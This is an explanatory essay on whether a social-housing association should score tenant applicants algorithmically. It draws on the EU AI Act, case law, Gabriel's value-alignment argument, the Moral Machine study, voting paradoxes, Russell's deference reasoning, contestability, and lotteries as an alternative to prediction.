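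One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Companies could reasonably complain about requirements whose details nobody had settled. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels only gave itself more time. The extra sixteen months matter more to applicants, because the Act does not require anyone to check a hiring or credit model for bias until they end.

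The omnibus may also help people test for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data for this purpose. Such tests often need data on ethnic origin, which privacy law restricts, so a clearer permission removes privacy law as an excuse for not testing.

A tenant score may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers creditworthiness and public authorities' decisions about essential benefits, which can include housing assistance. An association that allocates social housing for a town would probably come under it, and so might a score that mainly estimates whether someone can pay. But a private landlord who buys a score for "good neighbours" could argue that the score falls into neither category. The landlord would then have few obligations under the Act, unless the score broke the ban on social scoring.

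### Who checks the definition

Suppose the association uses only its own rent and complaint records, publishes its criteria, explains each refusal and has an officer review every flag. It also tests the results by ethnic group and can justify the differences it finds. It would probably satisfy most of the laws above. But it would still define a good tenant as one with no recorded trouble, and those laws would not require anyone to ask whether that definition is sensible.

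Courts sometimes examine what an organisation has chosen to measure. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a US employer defended its hiring tests by showing that people who scored well also received better rankings from their supervisors. The Supreme Court rejected this evidence, partly because the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell what they had been judging. A tenant score trained on caretakers' opinions would have the same weakness. In the South African case, the judges could compare a bank deposit with the ordinary meaning of income. Judges could make these comparisons because job performance and income are fairly definite. They have much less to compare a label with when it stands for honesty or being a good tenant.

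Legislators can also write part of a definition. Germany's earlier rules on credit scores allowed an unpaid debt to count only under certain conditions, for example if a court had confirmed it, or if the debtor had received repeated reminders and had not disputed it. The new § 37a also regulates when open claims count, according to Mittelstand Cafe. A similar rule for tenant scores would protect the woman who withheld her rent because the heating was broken, since she disputed the debt. With such rules, legislators settle moral questions one at a time, in public and for every landlord, but only for situations they have thought of.

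The European Commission leaves room for moral argument by asking regulators to consider general ethical principles, fairness and social justice when they decide whether a social score leads to disproportionate treatment. It doesn't say whose principles these are or what to do when they conflict. Two regulators could therefore cite the same passage and disagree about whether neighbours' two complaints about family lunches justify refusing someone a home.

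Judges have good reason to be cautious here. If a court rejected the board's definition of a good tenant, it would need another, and judges have no special knowledge of how people ought to live beside each other. But their caution means that the applicant's rights mostly concern facts and procedure. If she had twenty relatives to lunch every Sunday and her neighbours complained twice, she can ask to see the complaints, show that one was about a different flat, and have a person review her case. If both complaints are accurate, the officer can confirm the refusal in good faith, and she may have no legal way to argue that she is a good tenant despite them.

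## Whose standard should count, and when not to sort at all

The applicant who has twenty relatives to lunch every Sunday may have no legal way to dispute the board's definition of a good tenant, but she can still ask why it should count for more than hers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that AI developers should not answer such questions, as the board might, by claiming that their own idea is the correct one.

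Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that any current moral theory is wholly true, since each of the main Western ones leads to strange conclusions in some cases or leaves too many questions unanswered. Even someone who found the true theory could not prove it to everyone else. People who think carefully still reach different views about how to live, which John Rawls called the fact of *reasonable pluralism*. Building a single doctrine into powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore wants developers to look for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about the rest of morality.

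*Value pluralism*, which Isaiah Berlin defended, is the stronger claim that some values are truly distinct and no common scale settles every conflict between them. If so, even a board with one member might find that neither the reliable payer nor the kind neighbour is the better tenant overall. Gabriel's argument assumes only that people disagree and that they are free and equal. Somebody who rejected the second assumption would have no reason to accept the results, but it is a far weaker assumption than a full account of a good tenant.

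### Three routes to a shared standard

Gabriel first considers an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, because religious believers, social contract theorists and people who care mostly about welfare can all endorse them. However, Gabriel sees a trade-off between how widely a right is accepted and how much guidance it gives. Almost everyone accepts a right not to suffer violence, but it leaves most decisions open. Rights to goods such as housing give more guidance but have less support. Even with a firm right to shelter, the association would have to decide which of two homeless families should get the last flat.

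Gabriel cites a review of 84 published AI ethics codes, which found that their writers largely agreed on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is instead a way to consider what people would choose if they did not know who they were, and so might turn out to be the landlord, the neighbour or the mother in a hostel. Gabriel suggests that people in this position would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up at the bottom, but the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average welfare. The choice between these principles could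 change which family gets the flat.

People could also settle the matter by discussion and voting. Gabriel thinks this can give principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone cannot, because people have actually endorsed them. Someone must still decide who votes. If only current tenants do, applicants have no say in a rule that mainly affects them.

Later work has developed this last route. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that developers have to justify an AI system's behaviour to everyone it affects, not just its user. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the public's list overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's, and otherwise performed about as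 well. So public input can work in practice, at least for rules about a chatbot's manners and honesty, but the exercise didn't involve people competing with each other for homes.

### Asking millions of people

The largest attempt to collect moral preferences for a machine concerned driverless cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a game-like website that showed users 13 accidents per session. In each accident, a car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups, and the user clicks on the outcome she prefers. The site varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it mixed the factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

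"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Users also favoured executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

The researchers then sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The preferences for young and high-status characters were much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern one made up largely of Latin American countries. People in countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally. A firm that trained a scoring system on such answers would get a different standard depending on where it asked, and the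 system might learn to copy the inequality there.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a 14-member panel from law, philosophy, industry and other fields, had already rejected choices of this sort. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents, although it says that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that the German transport ministry adopted the ban on using age or gender. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion here, but warn that officials will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child to spare an older person.

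The public may agree with the commission more than the game suggests. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray asked people about general policies and let them choose equal treatment. People overwhelmingly chose it, regardless of the age, gender or status of those at risk. GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities also disappeared when researchers allowed indifference as an answer. A forced choice shows which way people lean when they can't choose equality. The policy question seems a better guide for anyone writing a rule, because it shows which rule people would support.

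Requiring equal treatment does not settle what the car should do. It could stay on course or choose at random, and either would need a defence. The Moral Machine's users chose to take part, so the survey's size does not make it representative. Even a perfect survey could establish only what most people think, and Gabriel points out that past majorities accepted serious injustices.

### When majorities go in circles

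Suppose the association lets three panels rank three applicants for its last flat. Rosa has never paid late but has drawn three complaints, and she now sleeps on a friend's sofa. Sam has paid late twice, has drawn no complaints, and wants to live nearer his job. Tess has paid late six times, five of them during a dispute over broken heating. She has drawn one complaint and lives in a hostel with two children.

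| Panel | Main concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff | Paying on time | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
| Current tenants | Peace and quiet | Sam | Tess | Rosa |
| Homelessness charity | Need | Tess | Rosa | Sam |

Two panels out of three prefer Rosa to Sam, two prefer Sam to Tess, and two prefer Tess to Rosa. Each panel's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. This lets the chair decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. If two applicants face each other first and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins. Awarding two points for first place and one for second doesn't help, because all three applicants get three points.

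A cleverer voting method cannot remove the difficulty altogether. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet four mild conditions at once:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
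- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Voting can still be useful. If the three panels ranked the applicants at random, a cycle would arise only about 6% of the time (12 of 216 combinations). Cycles cannot occur if an odd number of voters judge everyone on one shared scale, such as how strict to be about arrears, and differ only over the best point on it. They can arise when voters care about different things, as these panels do. The panels could instead give marks out of ten, which would avoid Arrow's theorem by recording how strongly each panel feels, but someone would then have to decide whether the charity's eight means the same as the finance team's eight.

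### Acting only where the definitions agree

The board could avoid choosing one definition by using several. Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for being unsure which moral view is right, even when the facts are clear. The table gives each applicant's estimated probability of a bad tenancy under three defensible definitions. The threshold for refusal is 0.5. Victor, a fourth applicant, has a long record of both arrears and complaints.

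| Applicant | Three months' arrears | Arrears, leaving out disputed rent | Two upheld complaints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | An officer decides |
| Sam | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Eligible |
| Tess | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | An officer decides |
| Victor | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Refused |

Another method weights each definition by how plausible it seems, then averages the results. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, Tess scores 0.48 and is eligible, but with 60%, 30% and 10% she scores 0.53 and the association refuses her. Gabriel objects to such methods in general because people who hold other reasonable views would choose other weights and have no reason to accept these. Waiting for agreement avoids that argument in the clear cases and leaves the disputed ones to someone who can ask about the heating.

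It also costs money. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, all three definitions flag 60 people and none flags 740. Staff must then review the other 200, which would take one officer about four weeks at 45 minutes each. Including another definition can add to these cases but never reduce them, so the board still has to decide which definitions are reasonable enough to include.

Agreement between definitions can also mislead. All three draw on the association's own files, so if caretakers recorded more complaints against one group, several definitions could share the error. In related work, Erik Jones and colleagues found that letting models abstain when they are unsure can raise overall accuracy while widening the gap between groups. The association would also need to check a sample of the cases where the definitions agree, especially the refusals.

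### Russell's uncertain machine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI systems in general should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from what people do. That uncertainty would give a system a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

For example, suppose a program estimates a 60% chance that refusing an applicant would do 4 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. Refusing outright has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10, or −1.6, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program instead refers the case to an officer who always knows which outcome would follow, the refusal goes ahead only when it does good, so referral is worth 0.6 × 4, or 2.4.

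Real officers make mistakes. If the officer is wrong with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth 2.4 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 2.4 − 6.4*e*. Above an error rate of about 38%, the program would do better to leave the applicant alone. The value of deference therefore depends on the quality of the officer's judgement, which can't be taken for granted. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. A machine that learned from biased decisions might also treat the bias as a preference it should satisfy.

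The calculation assumes that there is a right answer for the officer to report. Russell's machine can reduce its uncertainty about one person's wishes by watching her longer, but watching won't make the finance staff and the charity want the same thing. Russell recognises that a machine serving many people has to weigh their preferences against each other, which brings back the problems of voting and of adding up preferences.

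When a system passes a hard case to a human, the outcome can also depend on who is on duty. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reported in 2007 that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. The association could limit this by having two officers decide each disputed case separately and write down their reasons. If it also assigned cases at random, it could compare officers' refusal rates to see how much the decision depends on the officer.

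### What an applicant must be able to challenge

*Contestability* means that a person can challenge a decision and get it changed if she is right. An applicant may need to challenge three things. She might dispute the facts by showing that a complaint concerned another flat. She might accept the facts but dispute the label, because both complaints were about a violent former partner who came to her door. Or she might accept that two complaints about family lunches make her a bad tenant by the board's definition, but argue that the definition is wrong.

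Wang and colleagues argue that people who want to challenge a decision need an explanation of it, access to the data and details of the model, and a practical way to have mistakes corrected. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to meet this standard. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a child-welfare tool gave some families wrong scores, which they could not challenge because they did not know about the fault.

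Disputes about facts can succeed. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help, and 21% of them disputed errors and got at least one report changed. For 13%, a credit score changed too. An applicant without expert help would probably find fewer mistakes. Evidence about disputed labels is scarcer, partly because organisations seldom count these challenges separately. If the association counted them, it could see when officers keep overturning the same kind of label, which would be a good reason to rewrite the definition.

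Kidney allocation in the United States shows that people can influence a definition. Officials considered ranking patients by a score predicting how many years of life each would gain from a transplant. Wang and colleagues report that critics objected to the score's accuracy (an AUC of 0.68) and to its incentives, since a patient whose kidneys failed sooner would have a better chance of a transplant. The system that took effect in 2014, after about ten years of consultation, used predicted survival mainly to match the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of patients expected to live longest.

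Consultation had less effect in Amsterdam, where the city ran its Smart Check pilot even though benefit recipients had asked it to drop the system, while the kidney critics had a process that could change the proposal. If the association invites applicants to comment on its definition, it should say beforehand who will answer them and what the board is willing to change.

### The case against predicting individuals

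If proper appeals are expensive and people still dispute the definition, the association may be better off without a score. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate unless a developer shows how a particular system avoids seven flaws. The replies in the table are ones a defender could make.

| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
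| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may just be moving to another city, so extra teaching won't keep her | Staff can ask why, or test the remedy in a trial |
| The target is not the construct | Arrests stand in for crimes | Judges without software also rely on arrest records |
| The training data do not match the people scored | In some areas that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is over ten times rarer than in its data | Developers can adjust the tool with local data, if there are enough |
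| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two facts nearly matches COMPAS, which has 137 | A weak formula may still beat a person's guess |
| Errors fall unequally on groups | False positive rates in COMPAS | People's errors are unequal too, and better accuracy can narrow the gaps |
| Proper appeals remove the savings | COMPAS has used wrong criminal records that defendants could not correct | A short published formula is cheaper to explain and dispute |
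| People adapt to the measure | COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal | Designers can use facts that are harder to fake |

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven flaws in eight systems and found some evidence in all 56 combinations. In many, the evidence was partial and came from similar systems or their own analysis. They also chose especially consequential systems, so the results may not hold for milder ones. They partly accept this. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little justification, but a public body that seriously burdens people with nowhere else to go needs a lot. In the 2024 version of the argument, they put less weight on legitimacy in stating their thesis, and say that such systems fail by their own standards.

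Several of the replies share the weakness of making the system less automatic and so more expensive. A landlord who investigates why each applicant might fall behind on rent, adjusts the model for every town and hears appeals properly loses much of the saving that the software firm was selling. The replies about human error are more serious, because they suggest that the same flaws would remain, less visibly, after the association switched the software off.

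Teams that use a checklist to confirm they have done everything necessary before release have already assumed that there will be a release. Coston and colleagues offer a practical alternative, which is to ask first whether the decision can be turned into a prediction problem at all with the data available, then whether the model fits the values of the people affected, and then whether it will stay reliable as conditions change. The association's good-tenant score is hard to justify on the first question.

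### Whether people would do worse

The best evidence that people would do worse comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, compared a model with judges in New York City, who have to predict whether a defendant will return to court. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

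One estimate is that a model rating defendants' risk of missing court could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. An organisation that rejects a model because it makes mistakes should therefore find out how many mistakes its staff make.

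The study was a simulation, however. In 2011 Kentucky required its courts to consider risk scores, and Megan Stevenson later found only a small rise in the number of people released, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Reminders may also be a better remedy than prediction. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that they make defendants less likely to miss court. In New York, text messages reduced missed court dates by about a fifth among people with minor summonses, without anyone predicting who would forget.

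Kleinberg and other co-authors argued in 2015 that some policy problems require only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only knowing if it will rain. They proposed, for example, giving fewer hip and knee replacements to patients who would probably die within a year. Wang and colleagues reply that this would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived. That is a false discovery rate of 79%, in the terms used for the association's score.

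Bail is also an unusually favourable case for a model, because a defendant either comes to court or does not. Forecasting rent arrears is fairly similar, but forecasting whether someone will be a good tenant is not, and the New York results give little reason to trust such a forecast.

### Rules, lotteries and offers of help

If the association gives up individual predictions, it can publish rules that say who comes first, such as families in hostels and then people in overcrowded homes. US states did this with the first COVID-19 vaccines. Wang and colleagues observe that the categories took account of what people deserved as well as their risk, since health workers were vaccinated early partly in return for their courage. Ordinary people could understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an imagined state that replaces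 its minimum driving age with a risk score. Families could no longer plan when to buy a car, and teenagers who failed would face stigma without learning why.

Rules are often crude, organised groups can lobby for a place near the top, and officials seldom test whether the rules achieve anything. A rule can use statistics without scoring each person. Age, for example, helped to determine the order for vaccines because it predicts the risk of death. The association could do the same by finding out which kinds of household suffer most from a refusal and putting those households in a higher band.

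A rule may still leave more eligible households than flats. Wang and colleagues suggest a *partial lottery*, which selects at random among people who meet a minimum standard. We can estimate the downside of a lottery from the association's first table. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 would be bad tenants, and the score flagged 160 people, 90 of them wrongly. Suppose there are 600 flats.

| | Lottery among all 1,000 | Lottery among the 840 not flagged |
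|---|---|---|
| Bad tenants housed | about 60 | about 21 |
| Good tenants housed | about 540 | about 579 |
| A flagged good tenant's chance of a flat | 60% | 0% |
| An unflagged good tenant's chance | 60% | 71% |

Using the score has a real advantage, since it prevents about 39 bad tenancies and houses 39 more good tenants. The open lottery helps the 90 good tenants who are wrongly rated by the score. If the association held the lottery three times with the same odds, an applicant would have about a 6% chance of losing every time (0.4³). If it used a fixed score instead, it would refuse those 90 people every time. A less accurate score would have a smaller advantage, and the invented score is probably more accurate than most.

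A lottery also produces evidence that a score cannot. If the association drew some names at random, it could follow the tenancies of people it would otherwise have refused and find out whether its fears were justified. Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to choose who could apply for limited places in its public health insurance scheme, and researchers learned a good deal about the effects of insurance by comparing winners with losers.

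Equal chances are fair only among people with similar claims. Weerts and colleagues argue that a fair distribution depends on people's moral claims to a benefit. Tess and her children seem to have a stronger claim to the flat than Sam, who wants a shorter journey to work. The association could use published bands to decide who needs a home most, and draw lots only within a band. Someone with a proven record of violence towards neighbours might fall below the minimum standard, but that judgement would be about what he did, and he could dispute it.

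The association could also keep its score and use it only to offer help. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary phone call to a good tenant. But predicting who will struggle does not show what would help them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which all four critics of predictive optimization co-wrote with others, discusses this gap. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues found an example in Wisconsin, where schools used a system that accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. After nearly a decade of use, the system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that using information about students' schools and districts could direct help just as well as scoring individuals.

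An organisation can sometimes help people without scoring them. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper), Hilde Weerts discusses Amnesty International's view that the Dutch government might do better to stop using algorithms to detect fraud. Weerts thinks the algorithms could work in some cases if an agency did everything properly, but doubts they would be worth the expense and suggests preventing fraud instead. For the association, prevention might mean repairing broken heating before tenants withhold their rent.

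If it does offer help by score, it has to keep the scores away from the staff who allocate flats. Otherwise, when a tenant who accepted budgeting advice applies for a larger flat, an officer may treat the offer of advice as a sign that she cannot pay.
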